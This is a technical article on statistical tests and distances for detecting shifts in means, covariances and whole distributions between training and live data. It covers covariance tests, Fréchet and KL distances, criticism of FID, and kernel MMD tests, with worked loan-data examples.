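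The theory needs finite eighth moments and otherwise makes much the same assumptions as Chen and Qin's. One of these is that the inputs are linear combinations of nearly independent variables. This excludes most elliptical distributions, such as the multivariate t, in which one random factor scales all the features of an input together. For example, a turbulent day might make every price change large. *Two-Sample Covariance Inference in High-Dimensional Elliptical Models* (Dörnemann, 2025) extends the theory of the same statistic to elliptical data.

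Leaving out the self-products is safer than subtracting a bias formula derived for Gaussian data. Schott's 2007 test subtracts such a formula, and if the features are independent and have the t distribution with five degrees of freedom, the remaining bias is about three standard deviations of the statistic. Bai and colleagues found false alarm rates between 52% and 85% for Schott's test on such data.

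Like the ordinary squared distance between means, the Frobenius distance depends on units, so features on different scales need a common standardization first.

### Targeted tests and the largest changed entry

The test based on squared distance misses even a 20% rise in every variance half the time. A much simpler test adds up the 1,000 sample variances in each sample and compares the two totals. For Gaussian data, the difference between the totals has a standard deviation of about 4.5, so this test detects a 0.9% increase in every variance about half the time. It is more sensitive because it leaves out the 999,000 off-diagonal entries, which haven't changed but add noise to the squared distance. However, the total variance doesn't measure correlations, and increases in some variances can cancel decreases in others.

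Li and Chen give a version of their test that compares only the covariances between two groups of features. A bank could use it to check whether the relation between applicants' finances and the terms of their loans has changed, without the noise from the covariances within each group. The analyst has to choose the groups in advance.

For a change in a few unknown entries, the natural choice is a maximum-type test. For features k and l, let σ̂₁ and σ̂₂ be the two sample covariances and s₁ and s₂ the estimated variances of the products (Xₖ − X̄ₖ)(Xₗ − X̄ₗ) in each sample. The standardized difference is

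tₖₗ = (σ̂₁ − σ̂₂)/√(s₁/n₁ + s₂/n₂)

The test uses the largest |tₖₗ| over all p(p + 1)/2 distinct entries, which also identifies the pair of features to examine. In 2013, Cai, Liu and Xia used extreme value theory to derive a cut-off, which is about 5.3 for 1,000 features.

Suppose one correlation moves from 0 to 0.5. The squared Frobenius distance is 2 × 0.5² = 0.5, compared with a standard deviation of 20, so Li and Chen's test cannot detect the change. The standardized difference for that entry averages 4.7, which would be very strong evidence if the analyst had picked the pair in advance but is below the cut-off for a search over 500,500 entries. The correlation would have to move to about 0.57 for the search to have a 50% chance of detecting the change.

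The next table compares the three tests in this example at the 5% level, with Gaussian data and approximate probabilities of an alarm.

| Change in the live population | Total variance | Squared distance | Largest entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every variance rises by 1% | 0.61 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Every variance rises by 20% | nearly 1 | 0.50 | under 0.1 |
| Every correlation rises from 0 to 0.006 | 0.05 | 0.54 | 0.05 |
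| One correlation rises from 0 to 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.30 |

The third row shows the strength of the squared distance. With 200 inputs, a correlation of 0.006 is too small to detect in a single pair of features, but the squared distance adds up the effects of half a million such pairs.

The extreme-value cut-off assumes that most features are correlated with only a few others. Chang, Zhou and colleagues (2015), in *Comparing Large Covariance Matrices under Weak Conditions on the Dependence Structure*, point out that gene expression data often violate this, because genes with a common function form large correlated blocks. The distribution of the maximum also converges very slowly to its limit. They obtain the cut-off from the data instead, with a multiplier bootstrap:

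1. Compute each input's contribution to every covariance entry, and subtract the average contribution in its sample.
2. Multiply all of an input's contributions by one random number from the standard normal distribution, drawn separately for each input.
3. Recompute the standardized differences and record the largest. Repeat with new random numbers, and use the 95th percentile of the recorded values as the cut-off.

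Because every entry for an input gets the same multiplier, the simulated differences keep the dependence between entries. The method makes no assumption about the structure of the covariance matrices, but it needs comparable sample sizes and limits on how heavy the tails are. With lighter tails, p can grow faster relative to the sample sizes.

### Tests based on eigenvalues

A change can also lie along one direction that involves many features, as when a new common cause affects all of them slightly. Such a change may be too small in each entry for a maximum-type test to detect, and too small in total for a test based on the squared distance. If the variance along one direction rises from 1 to v in the example, the squared distance is (v − 1)², so Li and Chen's test has a 50% chance of detecting the change only when v is nearly 7.

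Comparing the largest eigenvalues of the two sample matrices is more sensitive here, but noise limits how small a change it can detect. With p = 1,000 features and n = 200 inputs, the largest sample eigenvalue is about 10.5 even if every true variance is 1. Random matrix theory shows that a single larger variance stands out from this noise only if it exceeds 1 + √(p/n), which is about 3.2. *A New Two-Sample Test for Covariance Matrices in High Dimensions* (2025) combines a comparison of leading eigenvalues with a sum-type statistic to detect both concentrated and widespread changes.

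Eigenvalues computed separately for each matrix contain no information about their directions. The bank's two covariance matrices have the same eigenvalues, about 110.5 and 14.5, because reversing the sign of the correlation changes only the directions. A test that compares these eigenvalues would miss the change. The likelihood ratio depends instead on the eigenvalues of Σ₁Σ₂⁻¹, which are 4 and 0.25, so the variance has quadrupled in one direction and fallen to a quarter in another.

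### Joint tests of means and covariances

A monitoring team seldom knows whether to expect a shift in the means or in the covariances. The simplest joint test adds a mean statistic to a covariance statistic, but the one with the larger standard deviation dominates the sum. In the example, the standard deviation is 0.45 for Chen and Qin's mean statistic and 20 for Li and Chen's covariance statistic. The mean test alone has 72% power to detect a squared mean shift of 1. The same shift moves the sum by only a twentieth of a standard deviation, so the joint test has a power of about 5.5%, hardly more than its size of 5%. Weights can reduce the problem, but they have to reflect the scales of both statistics.

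Yu, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Power-enhanced simultaneous test of high-dimensional mean vectors and covariance matrices*, combine p-values instead, which puts both tests on the same scale. They prove that the two statistics become independent as the samples and p grow, if neither the means nor the covariances differ. For Gaussian data, the sample mean and covariance are exactly independent. The theorem extends this to the two test statistics, in the limit, for a wider class of distributions. Let p_m and p_c be the p-values for means and covariances. Fisher's method computes

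J = −2 log p_m − 2 log p_c

Without a shift, J follows a chi-squared distribution with four degrees of freedom, so the 5% cut-off is 9.49. J exceeds this cut-off if both p-values are 0.09.

Fisher's method does best when both the means and the covariances change. If the mean test and the covariance test would each detect their own shift half the time, J detects the combination about 73% of the time, compared with 61% for running both tests at the 2.5% level. When only the means change, J is slightly less powerful than the two separate tests (about 0.59 compared with 0.62 in the example with a squared shift of 1).

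Before combining the p-values, Yu and colleagues make each statistic more sensitive to sparse changes. They split it into contributions from single features or covariance entries and standardize these. They then sum the contributions above a high threshold, multiply the sum by √p, and add the result to the original statistic. This extra term is zero with probability approaching 1 if nothing has changed. If even one contribution passes the threshold, the term is large enough to make an alarm practically certain.

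The choice of threshold matters a great deal at realistic sizes. In theory, a squared standardized difference has to exceed 2 log p for a mean and 4 log p for a covariance entry. With 1,000 features, at least one mean would exceed its threshold by chance about 18% of the time. In practice, Yu and colleagues multiply both thresholds by log log(n₁ + n₂), which is 1.79 in the example. This makes it very rare for a difference to exceed its threshold by chance, but a single covariance entry then has to differ by 7.0 standard errors. One correlation would have to move from 0 to about 0.8, a much larger change than the maximum-type test requires.

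The joint test makes the same assumptions as its two parts, including that no small set of directions dominates the variance. It also assumes that every feature has tails about as light as a Gaussian's and that log p grows more slowly than the fifth root of the sample size. A team that doubts these assumptions can calibrate J by permutation if the inputs are exchangeable, even if the two statistics are dependent.

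### The joint likelihood ratio

Niu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Simultaneous test of the mean vectors and covariance matrices for high-dimensional data*, extend the likelihood ratio to both moments. Let c₁ and c₂ be approximately the two samples' shares of the data, and let H be Hotelling's T² divided by n₁ + n₂ − 2. In each of a set of directions, let λ be the share of the within-sample variation that comes from the training sample. The statistic is

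L = Σ [c₁ log λ + c₂ log(1 − λ)] − log(1 + H)

The sum includes only values of λ strictly between 0 and 1, which allows p to exceed one or both sample sizes, though not their total. Standardizing L relies on random matrix theory and requires finite fourth moments and estimates of them. It requires no assumption about the structure of the covariance matrix, so a few dominant directions are not a problem. The statistic becomes unstable when p is close to the size of either sample, and it cannot be used in the example, where the 1,000 features exceed the 400 inputs.

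L has the same scale problem, since it is also a sum of a covariance part and a mean part. With 100 independent Gaussian features, 200 inputs in each sample and a squared mean shift of 0.3, Hotelling's test detects the shift about half the time. The same shift moves L by only about a fifth of a standard deviation, because the covariance part fluctuates so much. The joint likelihood ratio is therefore a poor substitute for a separate test of means.

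### Transforming the features before comparing covariances

Changing the coordinates can also increase power. If A is an invertible matrix, multiplying every input by A turns the covariances into AΣ₁Aᵀ and AΣ₂Aᵀ, which are equal exactly when Σ₁ and Σ₂ are. The bank could divide income and debt by their standard deviations and then use the sum and difference of the scaled values as features. When the correlation changes from 0.6 to −0.6, the variances of income and debt stay the same, but the variance of the sum falls from 3.2 to 0.8 and that of the difference rises from 0.8 to 3.2.

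*High-Dimensional Two-Sample Covariance Testing with Null-Preserving Transformations* (Shu and Zhu, October 2026) builds a covariance test on this idea. The test does not compare means, but its p-value could replace the covariance part of a joint procedure. It transforms both samples, averages the squared standardized differences tₖₗ² over all distinct entries, and takes its cut-off from a multiplier bootstrap. In the paper's simulations, the test without a transformation was far too conservative when the features were weakly correlated. The proposed transformation gives the pooled data the same moderate correlation between every pair of features. This brought the false alarm rate close to 5%, although no single choice of A is best against every change.

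The theory assumes finite eighth moments and requires the sample sizes to grow faster than the number of distinct covariance entries. The paper applies the test to 304 genes, comparing 141 tumours of one breast cancer type with 421 of another. The covariance matrix for 304 genes has 46,360 distinct entries, far more than the number of tumours, so support for using the test on data of this kind comes from the simulations.

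## Distances that combine mean and covariance, and how to read them

A p-value does not show how large a shift is or where it lies, so a monitoring team also needs a distance. The measures below all start from the training mean μ₁ and covariance Σ₁, the live mean μ₂ and covariance Σ₂, and the difference δ = μ₂ − μ₁.

To compare these distances, suppose two Gaussian features have mean 0 and variance 1 in both populations, but their correlation rises from 0 in the training population to 0.6 in the live one. Each feature has the same distribution in both populations, so every per-feature summary is unchanged. Along unit-length directions, the variance of the features' sum rises from 1 to 1.6, and the variance of their difference falls from 1 to 0.4.

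### The Mahalanobis and Fréchet distances

The squared Mahalanobis distance between the means is D² = δᵀΣ₁⁻¹δ, in squared standard deviations. If both populations are Gaussian with the same covariance matrix and contribute equally many inputs, the best possible classifier misclassifies a fraction Φ(−D/2) of them. For the bank's earlier shifts, this fraction is 39% when debts rise with incomes (D² = 0.31) and 29% when debts fall (D² = 1.25), compared with 50% for guessing. In the two-feature example, the means are equal, so D² is zero.

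The squared Fréchet distance adds a term for the covariances:

F² = ‖δ‖² + tr(Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁^{1/2} Σ₂ Σ₁^{1/2})^{1/2})

Many papers call F² itself the Fréchet distance. *A Brief History of Fréchet Distances* (Wu, 2026) traces the idea to a 1957 paper by Maurice Fréchet on the distance between two probability laws. For Gaussians, F² is the average squared distance that the training inputs move under optimal transport, meaning the smallest average that lets them take on the live distribution. For other distributions, F² is a lower bound on that average.

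When Σ₁ is the identity matrix, the covariance term is the sum of (√v − 1)² over the eigenvalues v of the live covariance matrix. In the example, this is (√1.6 − 1)² + (√0.4 − 1)² = 0.070 + 0.135 = 0.205. The square root is 0.45, so the inputs have to move a root-mean-square distance of about 0.45 standard deviations. F² is in squared feature units, so it is only meaningful if all features share a scale.

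### The divergence between fitted Gaussians

Adil and Błasiok (2025), in *Efficient and Provable Algorithms for Covariate Shift*, define the Kullback–Leibler divergence as the average logarithm of a density ratio. If the average runs over live inputs and the ratio compares the live density with the training density, two Gaussians give

K = ½ [δᵀΣ₁⁻¹δ + tr(Σ₁⁻¹Σ₂) − p + log(|Σ₁|/|Σ₂|)]

K is measured in nats, the natural-logarithm counterpart of bits. In the example, the trace equals p, so the two cancel and only the determinants remain. Friendly and Sigal describe the determinant of a covariance matrix as a measure of the volume the data fill. Here the determinant falls from 1 to 0.64, so an ellipse containing a fixed share of the inputs loses 20% of its area. This gives K = −½ log 0.64 = 0.22.

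A live input is therefore, as a geometric average, e^0.22 = 1.25 times as likely under the live Gaussian as under the training Gaussian. These ratios multiply across independent inputs, so the average ratio for twenty inputs is about 87.

The divergence is not symmetric, so averaging over training inputs instead gives a different value, 0.34. The divergence can also become very large when a nearly constant feature begins to vary. If a feature's variance rises from 0.0001 to 0.01, K is 47, while F² is 0.008. The large value may be useful if a previously stable sensor has started to fluctuate, but it may also come from a badly estimated training variance.

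### The CORAL distance and PCA reconstruction error

CORAL (correlation alignment) adapts a model to a new population by matching covariances. It uses the squared Frobenius distance tr((Σ₁ − Σ₂)²), which the version for neural networks divides by 4p². In the example, this distance is 0.72 before the division and 0.045 after it. The distance ignores the means, and its units are the fourth power of the features' units.

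Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the perpendicular directions along which a sample varies most. Let the columns of V be the first k such directions in the training sample. The reconstruction of an input x keeps only its position along them, and the error is the squared distance between x and its reconstruction. Over the live population, the error averages

tr((I − VVᵀ)(Σ₂ + δδᵀ))

This is the live data's variance in the discarded directions plus the squared mean shift in those directions, in squared feature units. *A simple procedure for the comparison of covariance matrices* uses a related idea. If two covariance matrices are similar, the principal components of one sample should explain similar amounts of variance in the other.

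After the bank divides income and debt by their standard deviations, the first principal component is their sum, and the discarded difference has a variance of 0.4. If the correlation changes from 0.6 to −0.6, the average reconstruction error rises from 0.4 to 1.6. But if incomes and debts both rise by two standard deviations, the error does not change, because the shift lies entirely along the component the reconstruction keeps. In the two-feature example, the training variance is the same in every direction, so the choice of component is arbitrary. Depending on that choice, the average error goes from 1 to anywhere between 0.4 and 1.6.

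### How the measures weigh the same change

For small changes, the covariance parts of the Fréchet distance, the divergence and the CORAL distance are almost the same sum with different weights. *Geometry-Aware Discretization Error of Diffusion Models* (2026) uses such an expansion of the Fréchet distance to study errors in image generation. Take the training sample's principal components as coordinates, with variances λᵢ, and let Δᵢⱼ be the change in each covariance entry. Then

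- the squared Frobenius distance is Σ Δᵢⱼ²,
- the covariance part of F² is about Σ Δᵢⱼ²/(2(λᵢ + λⱼ)),
- the covariance part of K is about Σ Δᵢⱼ²/(4λᵢλⱼ).

The next table gives the exact values when the variance along one direction doubles.

| Training variance in that direction | Squared Frobenius distance | F² | K |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10,000 | 17 | 0.15 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.17 | 0.15 |
| 0.01 | 0.0001 | 0.0017 | 0.15 |

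The CORAL distance almost entirely reflects the directions with the most variance, while the divergence depends only on the ratio of the variances. The Fréchet distance lies in between. The divergence gives small-variance directions too much weight if they contain mostly measurement noise, but the CORAL and Fréchet distances can miss a serious change if those directions contain rare but important combinations of features.

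### Tracing a total to its causes

The first step is to report the mean and covariance terms separately. In *Performance Drift Detection in Machine Learning as a Service (MLaaS)*, Kanneganti, Mistry and colleagues (2026) build a drift score for sensor data from these two terms.

*What Does Fréchet Distance Measure?* (Lee and Kim, 2026) splits F² by direction. Optimal transport moves each training input x to a new position T(x). The contribution of a direction w is the average squared movement along it, wᵀMw, where M is the average of (x − T(x))(x − T(x))ᵀ. Contributions from any complete set of perpendicular directions add up to F², and the leading eigenvectors of M are the directions that contribute most.

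The divergence K is the sum of contributions from the directions w that solve Σ₂w = rΣ₁w, where r is the ratio of live to training variance along w. *The Inappropriate Symmetries of Multivariate Statistical Analysis in Geometric Morphometrics* calls this relative eigenanalysis, a principal component analysis of one covariance matrix relative to another. Each direction contributes ½(r − 1 − log r), plus half the squared mean shift along w in units of the training variance.

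Suppose the bank's incomes and debts both rise by half a standard deviation while their correlation changes from 0.6 to −0.6. In standardized units, the two kinds of direction coincide:

| | Sum of income and debt | Difference | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared mean shift | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Training variance | 1.6 | 0.4 | 2.0 |
| Live variance | 0.4 | 1.6 | 2.0 |
| Variance ratio r | 0.25 | 4 | |
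| Contribution to F² | 0.90 | 0.40 | 1.30 |
| Contribution to K | 0.47 | 0.81 | 1.28 |

The sum accounts for 69% of F², mainly because the means moved along it. The difference accounts for 63% of K, because debts out of line with incomes used to be rare and are now common. A lender would want to know about both changes, so it is useful to list the directions with the largest and smallest variance ratios alongside the split of F².

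Even with thousands of features, a few directions may account for much of the distance. Lee and Kim compared photographs with pictures from the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5, using 2,048 internal features of an image classifier. One direction carried 24% of F², and the next two carried 3.8% and 2.5%. They related the directions to written descriptions of images and identified the first as simplicity of composition. Along this direction, the generated pictures were shifted towards single objects by 0.69 standard deviations. Along the second, the means agreed, but the generated pictures had 0.56 times the variance of the photographs.

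Splitting the distance by direction can also correct a plausible explanation. Lee and Kim found that a direction associated with overly regular structures accounted for 66% of the distance between real and generated protein structures, while the direction separating beta sheets (a common folding pattern) from helices accounted for only 5.5%. Earlier work had partly attributed the distance to a lack of beta sheets.

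Sampling error can produce extreme ratios even when nothing has changed. With 100 independent features and 200 inputs in each sample, the estimated ratios range from about 0.07 to 14 even if every true ratio is 1. With 10,000 inputs in each sample, they range from 0.75 to 1.33. In *Statistical applications of random matrix theory*, Mariétan and Morgenthaler (2020) therefore work out how the largest eigenvalues behave without a change before using them to compare two populations.

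A team can instead fix the directions in advance, for instance by using the principal components of the training sample. *Developmental bias predicts 60 million years of wing shape evolution*, a study of flies, compares covariance matrices along one fixed set of directions. The number of directions is at most the rank of the lower-rank matrix, since a variance ratio means little where one sample shows no variance. Another safeguard is to find the directions on one half of the live sample and measure the ratios on the other half.

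### Scaling and shrinkage

F² and the CORAL distance depend on the features' units, but the Mahalanobis distance and the divergence K do not. When the bank's correlation changes from 0.6 to −0.6 and the means stay the same, F² is 30.7 with both features in thousands of dollars and 0.80 after dividing each feature by its standard deviation. F² is 1.25 after whitening, a linear transformation that turns the training covariance into the identity matrix. K is 1.125 in all three cases.

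Dividing each feature by its training standard deviation is a sensible default. The live inputs need the same divisors, because dividing them by their own standard deviations would erase any change in variance. Whitening gives equal variance ratios the same weight but, like Hotelling's test, it magnifies errors in poorly estimated directions.

Adil and Błasiok cite standard results for Gaussians in which p features require a number of inputs on the order of p for the mean and p² for the covariance, at a fixed accuracy. Shrinkage stabilizes the covariance estimate by replacing a sample covariance matrix S with

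(1 − a)S + a(tr(S)/p)I

where a is between 0 and 1. This pulls all the estimated variances towards their average. For any positive a it also makes the matrix invertible, so the divergence exists even when p exceeds n.

Shrinkage also changes the distances. In the two-feature example, a = 0.2 lowers the live correlation from 0.6 to 0.48, which reduces F² from 0.205 to 0.125 and K from 0.22 to 0.13. Unequal shrinkage can create a difference between identical populations. Many methods use a larger a for a smaller sample, so they shrink a live batch more than the training sample. If the correlation is 0.6 in both populations but only the live estimate is shrunk, with a = 0.2, K is 0.02. With 250 such pairs of features, the total is 5. Using the same a for both samples avoids this, as long as the team keeps a fixed over time.

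### Raw inputs or a network's internal features

Raw features are a natural choice for a table of loan applications. In images, the covariances between pixels are numerous and carry little information about the objects shown, so monitoring teams often compare the internal features of a neural network instead, typically a few hundred to a few thousand numbers per input. *A Global Atlas of Digital Dermatology to Map Innovation and Disparities* (2026) computes the Fréchet distance between such features for every pair of 29 skin image collections, and treats pairs with a distance near zero as likely re-releases of the same data.

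If the features come from the layer just before the deployed model's output, a change in the inputs that doesn't affect the distribution of the features doesn't affect the distribution of the predictions either. Accuracy can still fall, because two kinds of input with different outcomes may have the same features. Comparing feature distributions won't detect a change in the proportions of these inputs. This change is covariate shift in the raw inputs, but in the features it is a change in their relation to the outcomes.

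The choice of network also determines which changes count as large. Lee and Kim added flickering motion blur to real videos and measured what share of F² aligned with the direction most closely associated with flicker. The share was 2% for features from I3D, a network trained to recognize actions, and 47% for features from VideoMAE-v2, a network trained on videos without labels.

Raw values from different networks are not comparable either. *HistoFID* (Bhat, Lalwani and colleagues, 2026), a study led by a pathology company, split one archive of tissue images into two sets and computed F² between them with six networks. The values ranged from 5.9 to 175.2 for the same images. The researchers propose dividing every distance by this within-archive value. The resulting ratio for a public archive was 16 to 17 with three networks and 7 to 8 with the other three. Dividing removes the scale of the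 features but not the differences in what the networks respond to.

The ratio also depends on the sample size. The within-archive value is almost entirely sampling error, which falls in proportion to 1/n, while a real shift stays the same. The study used 25,000 images per set, and with 50,000 a ratio of 17 would become about 33, so such ratios are comparable only at a fixed sample size.

### The debate over the Fréchet distance in image generation

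Most criticism of the Fréchet distance concerns the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), introduced in 2017 to evaluate image generators. FID is F² between real and generated images, computed on 2,048 features of the Inception image classifier. A lower value is supposed to mean a better generator.

The simplest problem is bias. Vashist, Santhosh and colleagues (2026), in *The Fault in Our Metrics*, compared random subsets of the ImageNet photo collection with the full training set of 1.2 million images. The score was 4.13 for 10,000 images, 1.37 for 30,000 and 0.85 for 50,000. They take this as a sign that a set of images can score well even if it covers the full collection poorly. Bias is a simpler explanation, because the score multiplied by the number of images is nearly constant, between 41,000 and 42,500.

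Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) prove in *Sample-Optimal Estimation of the Fréchet Inception Distance* that the worst-case bias for Gaussian data with p features is of order p²/n. For 100 independent features of variance 1, a known training distribution and 10,000 live inputs, F² averages about 0.26 when nothing has changed. That is more than the 0.205 in the two-feature example.

An older correction, FID∞, computes the score at several sample sizes and extrapolates to an infinite one. A straight line in 1/n through the first two ImageNet values gives (30 × 1.37 − 10 × 4.13)/20 = −0.01, close to the correct value of zero. *Calorimeter Shower Superresolution with Conditional Normalizing Flows* (2026) uses the same extrapolation for simulated particle showers. Chen, Li and colleagues propose two further estimators. VALE extrapolates with a curve instead of a line and gives noisier points less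 weight. RTD estimates the terms of the bias separately and subtracts them. The table gives their average errors over seven image generators.

| Estimator | 10,000 images | 50,000 images |
|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected | 3.59 | 0.63 |
| FID∞ | 0.21 | 0.14 |
| VALE, second order | 0.14 | 0.10 |
| RTD | 101.6 | 0.08 |

The errors are measured against RTD estimates from 300,000 images, but RTD also did best at 50,000 images when the reference came from FID∞ or the uncorrected formula. RTD failed at 10,000 images, so it may also be unreliable in monitoring, where a live batch may contain only a few hundred inputs. It is more practical there to draw batches of the same size from held-out training data, compute the distance for each, and see whether the live batch's distance falls within their range.

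*MIND* (Berthet, Wu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a measure that projects both samples onto 100 to 1,000 random directions, sorts the values along each one and averages the squared differences between the sorted lists. It needs no covariance matrix. The measure reliably distinguished real from generated images with 5,000 images per sample, while FID needed more than 10,000.

Another criticism concerns the Gaussian assumption. F² is defined for any distributions with finite variances, but it cannot detect a change that leaves the means and covariances the same. In *What FID Hides*, Chen (2026) optimized 512 images of visual noise to match the feature mean and covariance of real images. The noise scored 24.7, while held-out real images scored 58.6 (lower is better). Part of that gap is sampling error, because the noise images were fitted to the reference values while the real ones differed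 from them by chance. But more data doesn't fix the problem. With 25,000 inputs per sample, an artificial two-cluster distribution with matching mean and covariance scored 2.00, and real features scored 1.99.

Chen and Vashist et al. also object that a single symmetric score does not show whether the generated images vary too much or too little. The variance ratios show this by being above or below 1, so the objection applies to reporting only the total.

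Other objections matter more for ranking generators than for monitoring. In Lee and Kim's experiments, extra processing steps improved individual pictures but raised FID, and two-thirds of the increase came from a drift towards simpler compositions. FID correctly measured a growing difference from the photographs, which a monitor should detect, but that difference did not mean lower quality.

Developers can also train a generator to lower the score directly. Yang, Geng and colleagues (2026) did this in *Representation Fréchet Loss for Visual Generation* and reached an FID of 0.72, compared with 1.68 for real validation images, but the generated images were still recognizable as artificial. They also divided each distance by that of the validation images and averaged the ratios over six networks. Real images score 1 on this measure, and their best result was 1.89. *AdvFD* (2026) calls the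 underlying problem "Fréchet hacking", meaning that the generator improves much faster on the features it was trained to match than on others. Live inputs rarely come from a process that someone has tuned against the monitor, so sample-size bias and the choice of features are more pressing concerns in monitoring.

FID was still the standard score in late 2026, and no single replacement had emerged. *Metric Hub* (2026), a library of data-quality measures for medical AI, recommends processing both datasets identically, using enough samples for stable estimates, and comparing values only with each other, because no value is good in absolute terms.

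## What equal means and covariances can hide, and what kernel tests add

### Shifts that leave both moments unchanged

Suppose every training feature is an independent standard Gaussian, and every live feature is an independent fair coin flip worth 1 or −1. A flip has mean 0 and variance 1, and independent flips have covariance 0, so both populations have zero mean and identity covariance. The Mahalanobis, Fréchet and CORAL distances between them are therefore all zero, and more data does not change that. Yet a single input is enough to tell them apart, because a Gaussian variable practically never equals exactly 1 or −1.

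Testing each feature separately would reveal this shift. Just below the value 1, the cumulative fraction is 0.84 for the Gaussian and 0.50 for the coin flip, a gap of 0.34. With 1,000 features and 200 inputs in each sample, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test with a Bonferroni correction needs a gap of about 0.23 to detect a shift.

Other shifts escape the per-feature tests too. Suppose the bank's standardized incomes and debts are independent Gaussians in the training population. In the live population, each applicant's standardized debt equals their standardized income or its negative, with equal probability. Each feature is still a standard Gaussian, and the covariance is still zero because the two cases cancel. But anyone with an extreme income now has an equally extreme debt. The share of applicants more than two standard deviations from the average on both features rises from 0.2% to 4.6%.

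Matching two moments gives no guarantee when someone chooses the live data, because many different distributions share any given mean and covariance.

### A large move by a few inputs

A shift can also change both moments too little to notice. Suppose 1% of live inputs move five standard deviations along one direction, perhaps because one branch of the bank records a field incorrectly. The mean in that direction moves by 0.05 standard deviations, and the variance rises by about 25%, from 1 to 1 + 0.01 × 0.99 × 25 ≈ 1.25.

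With 200 inputs in each sample, about two live inputs have moved. Even if the analyst knows the direction, the difference in means is half a standard error, and a test of means detects it about 8% of the time. The difference in variances is about one standard error. If the analyst doesn't know the direction and there are 1,000 features, the squared Frobenius distance between the covariance matrices is 0.06, but Li and Chen's estimate of it has a standard deviation of 20.

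A cruder check does much better when the direction is known. It raises an alarm if any live input lies more than four standard deviations above the training mean in that direction. This detects the shift about 82% of the time, with a false alarm rate of about 0.6%. More data also helps the test of means, unlike in the coin-flip example. With about 3,500 inputs in each sample, it would detect the shift half the time.

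### Maximum mean discrepancy and energy distance

Kernel tests are designed to detect any difference between two distributions. A kernel k(x, y) measures how similar two inputs are. The most common is the Gaussian kernel, exp(−‖x − y‖²/γ), which is 1 for identical inputs and falls towards 0 as they move apart. The bandwidth γ controls how quickly it falls. By default, analysts set γ to the median squared distance between pairs of inputs, a rule called the median heuristic.

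Let X and X′ be two independent training inputs, Z and Z′ two independent live ones, and E an average over the populations. The squared maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) is

MMD² = E k(X, X′) + E k(Z, Z′) − 2 E k(X, Z)

The squared maximum mean discrepancy is large when inputs are more similar, as measured by a kernel k(x, y), to others from their own population than to those from the other population. The usual estimate is Chen and Qin's statistic with k(x, y) in place of the product xᵀy.

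The energy distance uses ordinary distances instead of similarities:

2 E‖X − Z‖ − E‖X − X′‖ − E‖Z − Z′‖

For a single feature whose training values are Gaussian and whose values in use are coin flips, the three averages are 1.167, 1.128 and 1, so the energy distance is 2 × 1.167 − 1.128 − 1 ≈ 0.205.

Gao and Shao (2021), in *Two Sample Testing in High Dimension via Maximum Mean Discrepancy*, treat MMD and the energy distance together, since the energy distance is a special case of MMD. The energy distance and MMD with a Gaussian or Laplace kernel are each zero only if the two distributions are identical. For a fixed number of features, the power of either test therefore approaches 1 against any change as the samples grow.

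A permutation test can supply the cut-off, but it recomputes the statistic for every shuffle. Gao and Shao instead divide the estimate by its standard error and use a cut-off from the normal distribution, which their theory justifies when there are many weakly dependent features. In their simulations with 50 features and 25 inputs in each sample, the false alarm rates were between 5.7% and 7.0%, compared with the nominal 5%.

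### What MMD detects when there are many features

The guarantee for fixed p does not specify how much data is enough. In *Kernel Two-Sample Tests in High Dimension*, Yan and Zhang (2022) let both p and the total sample size N grow, and determine which differences MMD can detect. Their theory covers the Gaussian and Laplace kernels and the energy distance.

| If N grows more slowly than | MMD chiefly detects differences in |
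|---|---|
| √p | means and total variance |
| p^1.5 | means and covariances |
| p^3.5 | the first four moments |

The third and fourth moments describe features such as asymmetry and heavy tails. If the populations differ only in moments beyond those listed, the test's power stays close to its size.

The explanation is a Taylor expansion of the kernel:

1. The squared distance between two inputs is a sum over p features, so it varies little relative to its average. For 1,000 independent Gaussian features of variance 1, the average is 2,000 and the standard deviation is 89, or 4.5% of the average.
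2. Over such a narrow range, a smooth kernel is almost a straight line. The expansion writes it as a constant, plus a multiple of the distance's deviation from its average, plus smaller multiples of that deviation's square, cube and so on.
3. The constant terms compare average squared distances, which depend only on the means and the total variances.
4. The linear term contains the products xᵀy, because ‖x − y‖² = ‖x‖² + ‖y‖² − 2xᵀy. If the kernel is exactly linear in the squared distance, or is simply xᵀy, MMD reduces to Chen and Qin's comparison of means.
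5. The squared term contains (xᵀy)², the ingredient of Li and Chen's covariance test. It adds a multiple of the squared Frobenius distance. Higher powers bring in higher moments.

Most of the noise comes from the linear term and has a standard deviation of order 1/(N√p). A change in the covariances alone, with the total variance fixed, contributes at most about 1/p to MMD². The signal-to-noise ratio is then at most about N/√p, which gives the first row of the table. If only the third or fourth moments differ, the signal is at most about 1/p², so the ratio is at most about N/p^1.5.

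Yan and Zhang checked this with 50 features that had mean and variance 1 in both samples but were Gaussian in one and Poisson counts in the other. Anyone looking at the data would notice that the counts are whole numbers, but the MMD test rejected hardly more often than its nominal level while N was small relative to p^1.5. With the Gaussian kernel, their formula gives a power below 20% even at 1,691 inputs per sample, the largest size they tried.

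### Kernel tests compared with direct tests

The same formulas show what a kernel test adds to tests of means and covariances. The next table uses the earlier example of 1,000 independent Gaussian features with variance 1 and 200 inputs in each sample. The MMD test uses a Gaussian kernel with the usual bandwidth, and all tests run at the 5% level.

| Change in the live population | MMD | A more direct test |
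|---|---|---|
| Means move, total squared shift of 1 | 0.72 | 0.72 (Chen and Qin) |
| Every variance rises by 1% | 0.06 | 0.61 (total variance) |
| Every variance rises by 20% | nearly 1 | nearly 1 (total variance) |
| Every correlation rises from 0 to 0.006 | 0.05 | 0.54 (Li and Chen) |
| Gaussian features become coin flips | 0.05 | nearly 1 (per-feature tests) |

Ramdas, Reddi and colleagues (2015) prove in *Adaptivity and Computation-Statistics Tradeoffs* that MMD with a Gaussian kernel and the energy distance have asymptotically the same power as Chen and Qin's test against shifts in the means. They call this a "free lunch", since the kernel tests can also detect other changes. The table shows that this extra ability may add little at realistic sample sizes. MMD does, however, detect a rise of about 5% in every variance in half of cases, which makes it more sensitive to this change than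 Li and Chen's test but less sensitive than a simple comparison of total variances.

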